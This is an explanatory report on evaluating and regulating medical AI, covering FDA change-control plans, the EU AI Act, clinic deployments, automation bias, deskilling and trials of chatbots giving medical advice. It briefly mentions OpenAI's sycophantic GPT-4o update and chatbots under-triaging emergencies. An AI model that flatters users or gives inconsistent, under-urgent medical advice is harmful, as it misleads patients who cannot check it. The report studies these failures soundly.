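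A hospital deciding what to buy therefore has almost no public evidence of better health to go on. This doesn't mean that 1,354 devices are unsafe, since makers may have run studies that they never published or registered. The search depended mainly on links in the FDA's summaries, so it could also have missed trials that universities and hospitals ran after authorisation. Some of the 1,357 are probably successive versions of the same product. In Alshahrani's later count, 1,614 authorisations covered 1,195 distinct devices.

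Many of these devices don't need a trial that counts deaths. About a quarter of the authorisations in Alshahrani's count are for imaging equipment, such as ultrasound machines and scanners with AI features. If software makes a scan less grainy, tests of image quality and of radiologists' accuracy may be enough. The sepsis alert is different because its purpose is to get patients treated sooner, and testing its accuracy alone can't show whether that happens.

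The review also didn't compare AI devices with other devices, so the gap may be an old problem with device regulation. The review's best-known example of failure, Epic's first sepsis model, didn't need FDA clearance, so it isn't evidence that the FDA's process failed. The researchers cite another group's finding that makers had recalled 6% of 950 AI devices, but they didn't check whether recalls were more common among devices with less evidence.

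The three devices evaluated on patient outcomes aren't necessarily safe either. A trial can have a disappointing result, and even a trial with a good result may be too small to reveal rare injuries. If *n* patients use a device and none is seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For 2,000 patients, that is 150 in 100,000. The maker of the sepsis alert set a limit of 5 in 100,000 for harm this severe. To confirm that the alert meets this limit, the maker would need about 60,000 patients with no such injuries.

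### Planning changes in advance

A maker must normally submit a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in its intended use. It can make smaller changes without a new submission if it documents them. Retraining a model can easily count as a significant change, so a maker might have to submit again each time it wants to fix a weakness. Few did so in the early years. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* covers 69 AI devices for reading medical images that the FDA had listed by June 2022, and makers had resubmitted eight of them with improvements.

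Delaying improvements can hurt patients too. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which the performance of models that predict kidney injury drifted over time, and updating the models could improve it.

Congress created a way around repeated submissions in December 2022. A maker can now include a *predetermined change control plan* with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can later make the listed changes without applying again. The agency explains what a plan should contain in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance that the FDA reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

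- The *description of modifications* lists specific changes that the maker can test. It states whether people or the software itself will make each change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It includes the pass marks, chosen in advance.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the maker will control the risks.

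The plan can cover software that updates itself, but it can't extend a device beyond its intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, say the protocol should also cover when the maker will *roll back* an update, returning users to the previous version. If a maker departs from the plan, the FDA can treat the device as unlawful. Most changes to the plan itself need a new submission.

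The 2022 law also requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version from before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, the competitor could claim equivalence to software that no reviewer had examined.

### Two changes to the sepsis alert

Suppose the sepsis alert detects 88% of cases and sounds for 5% of patients without sepsis. Nurses complain about the false alarms, and the maker wants to retrain the model on records from more hospitals. The inputs, patients, users and response would stay the same. The FDA gives a similar example of a change that can fit a plan, in which a maker retrains patient-monitoring software to reduce false alarms.

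In the description, the manufacturer might say that retraining will cut false alarms from 5% to 4% or less without lowering sensitivity by more than a stated margin. Under the protocol, it would then reserve test records from hospitals whose data were not used in training. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity might have to be at least 85%. If the true sensitivity is 88%, meeting that requirement takes about 600 patients with sepsis, or 20,000 admissions if 3% of patients have it. The protocol might also rule out a drop of more than 3 percentage points in any listed age group.

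The impact assessment would weigh the benefit of less wasted time for nurses against the risk that a quieter alert misses more cases in some group. It would also consider the combined effect of changes. If the plan lets the maker accept readings from a new brand of monitor too, each change might be harmless alone, but together they could push scores too low.

The maker retrains the model. False alarms fall to 3.8% and overall sensitivity rises to 89%, but sensitivity among patients over 80 falls from 86% to 79%. The new version is better on average, but this drop makes it fail, so the maker can't release it under the plan. If it had passed, the maker would have recorded the results, told users what had changed and released it without asking the FDA again.

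The pass marks only work if the maker can't keep testing new versions until one passes by chance. Suppose an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing. If the maker tests ten such versions, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Reusing test records creates a related problem, because developers gradually learn which choices do well on them. A good protocol therefore limits the number of attempts and replaces the test data from time to time. The FDA doesn't see each result before release, so much depends on the maker's discipline and on later inspections.

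Suppose the maker wants to offer the alert on maternity wards. The intended use excludes pregnant patients, so this change needs a new submission even if the code stays the same. By contrast, retraining can change every number inside the model and still fit the plan. Brown and Szewczyk give similar examples for software that examines skin lesions. A plan could let the software run on more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but the maker would need a new submission to offer it directly to patients.

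### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act has a similar rule. Once its high-risk duties apply to medical devices, a *substantial modification* will require a new assessment. A change is substantial if the maker didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements, or if it alters the intended purpose. The Act explicitly exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the maker determined those changes in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

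The EU would probably treat the two changes to the sepsis alert the same way as the United States. If the maker had planned the retraining and its tests from the start, the new version wouldn't need another assessment under the AI Act. Using the alert on maternity wards would need another assessment because it would change the intended purpose. The main difference is that the FDA authorises the plan in the United States, while in the EU a notified body would review it as part of the maker's file.

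EU device law already applies, separately from the AI Act. A maker needs its notified body's approval for changes to a certified device that could affect its safety or performance, and the law currently has no formal equivalent of the American plan. EU makers can't rely on the AI Act's treatment of planned changes until the Act's duties begin in August 2028. Even then, a change that isn't a "substantial modification" under one law may still need approval under the other.

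### How an update can injure patients

In the 2026 radiology study, 44.9% of the devices had been updated. We can't tell from that figure how many updates changed a model, since a new version may only fix a security flaw. The study found links among software defects, recalls and adverse events, including injuries. But Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that the records don't fully connect software versions with later events, so nobody knows how often updates hurt patients.

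Some updates are obviously dangerous, such as the hypothetical one in *Navigating regulatory and policy challenges for AI enabled combination devices* that makes a device release a higher dose of a drug. Less obviously, an update can injure people even when it improves the model itself.

An update can make predictions more accurate and still cause an alert to miss patients if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the first version of the sepsis alert predicts twice the true risk. A hospital finds by experience that a threshold of 20% works well. At that threshold, the alert sounds for patients whose true risk is at least 10%. The maker then corrects the calibration, but nobody changes the threshold. A patient with a true risk of 15% used to score 30% and set off the alert, but now scores 15% and doesn't. The AUC is the same and the predictions are more accurate, yet the alert no longer sounds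 for patients whose true risk is between 10% and 20%.

Updates can also make what users have learned about a system wrong. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with sepsis, the old version misses 20, of whom 15 are on dialysis. The nurses have noticed that the alert is poor for dialysis patients, so they examine these patients regularly whatever it shows. They catch all 15, and five cases go undetected. The new version misses only 12 patients, two of them on dialysis. The nurses still check dialysis patients themselves and catch those two, but they trust the alert for everyone else, so ten cases go undetected.

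| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the alert misses | 20 | 12 |
| Missed cases the nurses catch | 15 | 2 |
| Cases nobody catches | 5 | 10 |

Although sensitivity has risen from 80% to 88%, twice as many patients go untreated. The nurses will probably adapt in time, but they may need months to notice because each sees few missed cases.

Under the FDA's guidance, makers should tell users what changed, what evidence supports the change and how to use the new version safely. These nurses need to know which patients the alert now misses, so a notice of "improved performance" would not help them. Before switching, a hospital can run both versions on the same recent patients, count the alerts at its current threshold and review the patients for whom the versions give different results. It also needs a way to return to the old version quickly, as OpenAI did after its sycophantic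 update to GPT-4o.

### More evidence or earlier access

Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to require evidence in stages. Before authorisation, makers would test devices on past records from varied patients. Around the time of authorisation, they would follow at least 500 patients in ordinary care. After authorisation, they would run trials with at least 2,000 patients and measure outcomes such as death and serious illness. The researchers blame the present gap in evidence largely on incentives. Investors reward authorisation, and insurers may pay for a device whether or not it improves health, so a company gains little from running a long trial.

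The opposing argument is that waiting for a device also harms patients. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) responded in October, warning that poorly designed rules, whether too strict or too loose, could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, who have money at stake, but delays do harm patients. If a sepsis alert would save 50 lives a year, a two-year delay would mean 100 deaths that it would have prevented.

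Nobody knows in advance that an alert will save those lives, however. Let *q* be the probability that a device helps. If it helps, it prevents *b* deaths a year, and if it doesn't, it causes *h* deaths a year. A trial before release takes *D* years and, for simplicity, always gives the right answer. Without the trial, a harmful device stays in use for *T* years before anyone notices. The trial saves lives on average if:

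(1 − *q*) × *h* × *T* > *q* × *b* × *D*

With *b* = 50, *h* = 20 and *D* = 2, if the device has a 70% chance of helping, the trial is worthwhile only if the harm would otherwise go unnoticed for more than about 12 years. If the chance is 40%, the threshold falls to a little over three years.

Whether an AI device should need a trial depends on how much confidence earlier tests justify and how visible the harm would be. A surgeon can often see that software has measured a bone wrongly. When a patient dies of sepsis after an alert failed to go off, staff may not connect the two, because some patients with sepsis die even with correct care. The case for a trial is therefore much stronger for the sepsis alert than for the measuring tool. A single requirement for all AI devices would delay harmless scanner features and might still be too weak for the alert.

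A trial can sometimes run during a gradual release. A hospital group that can't install an alert everywhere at once could draw lots to decide which hospitals get it first, then compare their patients with those at hospitals still waiting. Patients would lose little, because most of the hospitals had to wait anyway. The Kenyan trial of nearly 10,000 patients shows that researchers can run a randomised trial of an AI tool in ordinary clinics. Staged authorisation, an idea also under discussion in the UK, could make wider release depend on the results.

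Software changes make such trials harder to interpret, because the maker may have replaced the tested version by the time a trial ends. The change control plan could state which updates leave the trial's results applicable. The results could reasonably still apply to a retrained sepsis alert that flags nearly the same patients at nearly the same time. If the new version sent half as many alerts, nurses would act differently, and the old trial would no longer show whether patients benefit.

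## Fitting a system into clinical work

A system can pass its tests, get authorised and still harm patients once a hospital installs it. The images it receives may be too dark to read, or there may be no appointments for the patients it flags. Staff may start ignoring its alarms or accept its wrong answers.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and patients can go blind if nobody catches it early. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and emailed the images to a specialist elsewhere. They often saved up several weeks' worth of normal-looking images before sending them, and results usually took another week or two.

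Google had developed a model that found signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle return a result within ten minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) studied its use in 11 Thai clinics. Over eight months, the Google researchers repeatedly visited the clinics, interviewed nurses and watched them screen patients.

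The model rejected blurred or dark photographs, which can hide disease. But nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images. The patients in those images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong. For some, that meant losing a day's work or finding a lift. Nurses also lost time retaking pictures.

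Slow internet connections caused further delays because the software sent each image to remote computers for analysis. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that only 10 of them got through screening in the first two hours.

Rejecting a bad image is a form of abstention, and it protects the patient only if someone else then provides an answer. Beede (2020) explained in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team changed its procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images with the patient's records before deciding on a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, but it also used the specialist time that the software was supposed to save.

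Interviews and observation can't show how many patients skipped the extra appointment, or whether any lost their sight as a result. The system also had clear benefits. Nurses could refer patients with a positive result at once, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own.

The model itself worked well on live patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a study co-funded by Google, reports a test on 7,651 people at nine sites in Thailand's national screening programme. The model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. But 2,412 patients (31.5%) needed a referral because of disease, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. Even an accurate model can therefore refer more patients than a clinic can see.

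### Unreadable images and missed appointments

Other clinics have had similar trouble. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 review of eye-screening systems in use, describes one study in which the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Using the AI increased referrals by 72%.

Software that accepts more images isn't necessarily safer. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes software at an Indian health centre that graded more than 99% of the eyes it examined. Human graders considered 50 of the 686 eyes unreadable, including 21 with cataracts, but the software flagged only four. It also found just 9 of 34 cases of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina that can damage sight. Those misses may be unrelated to image quality. Still,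 a patient who gets a normal result from an unreadable image has no reason to come back.

Patients who get a correct referral may not attend, though getting the result immediately can help. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025), a review of AI for diabetic eye disease, reports a randomised trial in Rwanda with 275 patients who needed a referral. Of those who received an AI result immediately, 51.5% saw a specialist, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader.

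If a clinic combined the Thai model's sensitivity with the Rwandan attendance rate, about 47% of patients with sight-threatening disease would reach a specialist (0.914 × 0.515). A perfect model would raise that only to 51.5%, while getting 80% of referred patients to attend would raise it to 73%. Such a clinic would do better to spend its money on transport and reminders than on a more accurate model.

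Clinics also need to count the patients whose images could not be graded. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025), which pools studies of referrals, found that the studies lacked data on these images. The studies' attendance figures may therefore leave out the people most likely to drop out.

### Alarms that staff stop answering

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to respond less to alarms after hearing many of them, especially if most are false. A recent example comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can draw a box on the screen around anything suspicious.

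*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (2026) analyses 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital. Doctors using AI found at least one adenoma in 49.9% of patients during their first three procedures of the day, but in only 39.9% during later procedures. Without AI, the rate was 39.4% early in the day and 40.9% later. Ordinary tiredness is an unlikely explanation for the drop, since the rate without AI stayed steady, but the drop doesn't prove that doctors were ignoring the AI's alerts.

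*When AI Meets Expertise* (Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies have counted 26 or 27 false AI alerts per colonoscopy. Most last only a moment. Barkun's team interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, the doctors who perform these examinations. Those early in their careers tended to check every alert, while most of those late in their careers found the alerts distracting and stopped using the system. Thirteen people are too few to establish that pattern, but a hospital shouldn't assume that its staff will use a system as consistently as doctors do in a trial.

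A hospital can estimate in advance how much work the invented sepsis alert would create. Suppose it admits 1,000 patients a week, 30 of whom develop sepsis. The alert catches 88% of those cases and sounds for 5% of the other patients, producing about 26 correct alarms and 49 false ones. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to examine each patient, the alarms take up about 19 hours of nursing time a week.

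That estimate assumes one alarm per patient, but software that recalculates the risk every hour can sound repeatedly for the same patient. Tuttle and colleagues counted hour by hour at hospitals near Boston and found 24 false alarms for each correct one. At that ratio, 26 correct alarms would come with 624 false ones, and answering all 650 would take about 163 hours, or a week's work for four full-time nurses. If the hospital doesn't hire more nurses, those it has will either neglect other patients or stop answering the alarms.

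### Trusting wrong advice

Staff who do pay attention to a system may trust it too much. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested for this automation bias in a randomised study of 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

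Each participant was to assess two cases without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the AI's predictions were systematically biased. The researchers randomly chose about half the participants to see image-based explanations, which typically highlight the parts of an X-ray that influenced a prediction.

| What clinicians saw | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 percentage points |
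| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to biased AI, and that difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so a modest benefit is still possible. Even with the explanations, clinicians' accuracy remained well below their unaided level.

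Without explanations, the biased predictions did about four times as much damage as the standard ones did good, so the two effects would cancel out if roughly one case in five received biased advice (2.9 × 0.8 ≈ 11.3 × 0.2). This is a rough guide, because clinicians who rarely see bad advice may be less alert to it. These were also written cases with no patient at risk, although clinicians in Kenya acted on more than half of the harmful suggestions they received from a language model.

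Later research gives little reason to expect more from image explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% when they also saw explanations, but the second gain wasn't statistically significant. A highlighted patch shows which part of the image the model relied on, but the model's conclusion may be wrong even when that part is the right one.

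Another approach is to withhold some of the AI's recommendations. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a study in which selectively withholding them reduced automation bias. A hospital could also ask clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's, so they can compare the two. That takes extra time, and clinicians in a hurry may enter a quick guess.

The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. That awareness is a weak safeguard if a reviewer has only 30 seconds per case. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe recent work arguing that human oversight also depends on knowledge, time to think, authority to disagree and a real chance to intervene.

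### What a human reviewer catches

Makers and hospitals often cite human review as a safeguard, but its value depends on the *catch rate*, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects. If an AI system makes errors in 50 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate leaves 20 uncorrected, while one with a 30% catch rate leaves 35.

Reviewers also make mistakes of their own by overruling correct outputs. Let *N* be the number of cases, *e* the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *r* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The number of errors after review is:

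*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) + *N* × (1 − *e*) × *r*

| | AI errors | Catch rate | Errors missed | Errors added if *r* is 2% | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 50 | 60% | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| Less careful reviewer | 50 | 30% | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| Better AI, less careful reviewer | 30 | 30% | 21 | 19 | 40 |

With the less careful reviewer, 54 errors reach patients, compared with 50 if the AI worked alone. A better model may not help. If staff relax because the AI has improved, and their catch rate drops from 60% to 30%, slightly more errors get through than before, as the last row shows. A hospital should repeat the calculation for dangerous errors, which matter more.

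To measure the catch rate, a hospital can test staff on realistic cases with known answers, including some with wrong AI outputs. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) describes a useful format. Doctors looked at 20 chest X-rays and said whether each showed a collapsed lung or needed a further scan. They then saw the AI's marking and said whether they would order the scan. Comparing their answers before and after shows when the AI changed a doctor's mind.

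Some participants should see the same cases without AI, because people also make mistakes unaided. If 20% of unaided doctors choose a particular wrong diagnosis, and 50% do so when the AI suggests it, the AI probably accounts for the extra 30 percentage points. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) includes a comparison with unaided participants in a trial with simulated patients.

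The test can cover explanations too. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes showing clinicians recommended insulin doses with scrambled explanations, without telling them the explanations were faulty. If clinicians find the scrambled explanations as persuasive as the real ones, the real ones aren't helping them check the dose.

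If 20 nurses each see five wrong outputs, the test produces 100 results, enough to measure a catch rate of 60% to within about 10 percentage points. The margin is somewhat wider if answers from the same nurse are similar, as they tend to be. Wrong outputs should also be rare. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' study were biased, and participants who notice that many mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be at work. For five wrong outputs to represent an error rate of 5%, each nurse would need to see 100 cases, perhaps over several sessions.

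After launch, a hospital can use real cases to estimate the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers correct. Suppose reviewers change 40 of 1,000 outputs, and independent experts agree that 25 of those changes corrected an error. The experts then examine a random 200 of the 960 outputs that the reviewers accepted and find five errors, which suggests about 24 among all 960. The catch rate is 25 / (25 + 24), or 51%. Because the sample contained only five errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 76%, so the hospital should check a larger sample. The hospital would learn much less from counting only how often reviewers overrule the AI, since they might be overruling the wrong outputs.

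### Whether routine use erodes skill

Clinicians who rely on AI may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

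The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma or cancer in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it was introduced, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) on days when they worked without it. Differences in patients' age, sex and symptoms didn't account for the fall.

Other changes might explain the drop in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could have reduced detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and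 thought they might have changed their habits instead.

Detection was 25.3% on procedures with AI, also below the original 28.4%, though that difference could be chance. One explanation is that the new patients had fewer adenomas or the busier schedule made doctors less thorough, with or without AI. Another is that doctors had begun to search less carefully and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if the second explanation is right, trials that compare AI with unaided doctors may exaggerate its benefit, because using AI has made doctors worse at working without it. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed, so there was no sign that doctors were missing more of the most worrying growths.

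A Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
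|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss might be temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest. The experienced Norwegian doctors also detected no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

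A three-year study in Japan also found no decline in adenoma detection without AI. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. The study was observational, so the groups may have differed in some unrecorded way. Still, the total number of adenomas found could be a poor proxy for preventing cancer if the extra ones found with AI are mostly harmless.

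Trainees face a different risk. They may never learn to do what the software does for them, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) calls "never-skilling". *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. AI helped less experienced doctors find more adenomas, but its effect on their later work without AI is unknown. The Norwegian results are mildly reassuring, although three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period.

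The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak. More plausibly, doctors search less carefully while AI is part of their routine, which would still hurt patients whenever the software fails. Randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work with and without AI in a random order, could test this better. Meanwhile, a hospital can schedule regular sessions without AI and track what its doctors find.

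### Checks before launch

Before switching on the sepsis alert, the hospital should rehearse a whole shift with the nurses who will use it. They should follow a simulated patient from the first blood pressure reading to the first dose of antibiotics, timing each step and noting where information is delayed. The hospital should do this on both day and night shifts, and on the ward with the worst wireless connection. In the Thai clinics, a rehearsal with ordinary lighting and a full waiting room would probably have exposed both the rejected images and the slow uploads.

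The next check is whether the hospital has enough staff to respond to the alarms, both over the week and in the busiest hours. At 650 alarms a week, the hospital gets about 93 a day. If a third of them arrive in the two hours after the morning blood results, the examinations will require almost eight hours of nursing time, so about four nurses would have to do nothing else during those two hours. The hospital can add staff. It can also reduce the number of alarms by raising the threshold or muting repeated alarms, but it then risks missing more cases.

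Nurses should also practise with wrong advice, including cases where the alert fails to sound. The maker guessed that staff would rely on the lack of an alert in 10% of missed cases, and the system stays within the maker's safety limit only if the true figure is below about 14%. To check the guess, the hospital can present nurses with simulated patients who are plainly deteriorating while the software shows a low score. If the nurses accept the low score in 10 of 100 tests, the true figure could still be as high as 18%, so the hospital would need more tests or another safeguard.

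Finally, every possible output needs someone to act on it. A plan for the sepsis alert might look like this:

| What happens | Who acts | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sounds | The patient's nurse examines the patient | 30 minutes | The software calls the nurse in charge |
| Software shows "no score" | The patient's nurse checks for signs of sepsis by hand | One hour | The patient appears on the nurse in charge's list |
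| Nurse suspects sepsis | The ward doctor decides on treatment | 30 minutes | The nurse calls the hospital's emergency team |
| Software stops working | The nurse in charge starts regular manual checks | Immediately | The site manager takes over |

The plan should name roles rather than individuals, so that it still works when someone is on holiday, and it should say who can switch the alert off. Sebin and Karaman Sebin recommend tracking unresolved outputs, which here would be alerts with no recorded response by their deadline. In a screening programme, patients should stay on the list until they have seen the specialist, since a referral alone isn't treatment.

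## Testing language models that advise clinicians and the public

The hypothetical sepsis alert has only a few possible outputs, so a hospital can decide in advance who responds to each. A language model that gives medical advice can write something different every time. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA thinks the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

The same message can also get different replies, because a language model usually picks each new fragment of text partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In the Kenyan trial, the clinics ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, which makes replies to identical messages more alike. A low temperature doesn't ensure that two patients who describe the same problem in different words get the same advice.

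Many health chatbots run on another company's model, and that company can change it without the chatbot's maker knowing. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o reached ChatGPT's users in about a day. A health chatbot may therefore differ from the version its maker tested a few months earlier.

Users may be unable to spot a chatbot's mistake. A doctor can recognise an absurd dose, but patients often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

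### Strong results on simulated cases

Language models now do very well on medical cases. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system got 83% of very hard published cases right, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system got 80% and the physicians 47%.

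A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), says that Microsoft's diagnostic system did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from these underlying models. It adds that the comparison left out specialists, who would normally handle such hard cases.

Unlike simulated patients, who answer every question accurately, real patients forget when the pain started, leave out embarrassing symptoms or stop replying. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also didn't measure patient outcomes, though Microsoft plans a hospital study.

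Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center included real emergency cases in their tests of an OpenAI reasoning model, which brought the tests closer to ordinary practice. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). In one case, it correctly flagged lupus, an autoimmune disease, as a possible cause of a patient's illness. But the model was working from records that hospital staff had written, whereas a member of the public has to decide alone which symptoms to mention.

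### When the public asks the questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

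The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
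| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Participants with a model chose the right action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

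The table shows that the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants had little success picking out the correct ones.

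The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Standard tests would have missed most of this. The models usually passed licensing-exam questions on the same conditions, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on those questions while people using it scored below 20%. Simulated participants, played by a language model, did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), co-author Adam Mahdi compared testing with diverse, real users to the clinical trials that new medicines need.

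All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. That alone would probably change little, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario. Newer models could help more by asking better follow-up questions, giving one clear recommendation and judging urgency better, but another trial is needed to find out whether they do so with ordinary users. Participants in this trial were also imagining their symptoms, and people who are really ill might describe them more fully, or panic.

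In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it recommended less urgent care than needed in about half of its responses to emergencies. The test involved no real users, so it didn't measure what patients would have done. But the mistakes were in the advice itself, so users could not have prevented them by describing their symptoms more clearly.

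### The Kenyan studies

Three studies of Penda Health's clinics in Kenya cover two versions of their AI tool for clinicians, both based on GPT-4o.

| | Record review | Penda and OpenAI study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Clinicians press a button for advice | Runs automatically, with green, yellow or red alerts | Runs automatically, with green, yellow or red alerts |
| Size | 1,469 consultations | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
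| Main measure | Harmful advice | Clinicians' errors | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | Harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

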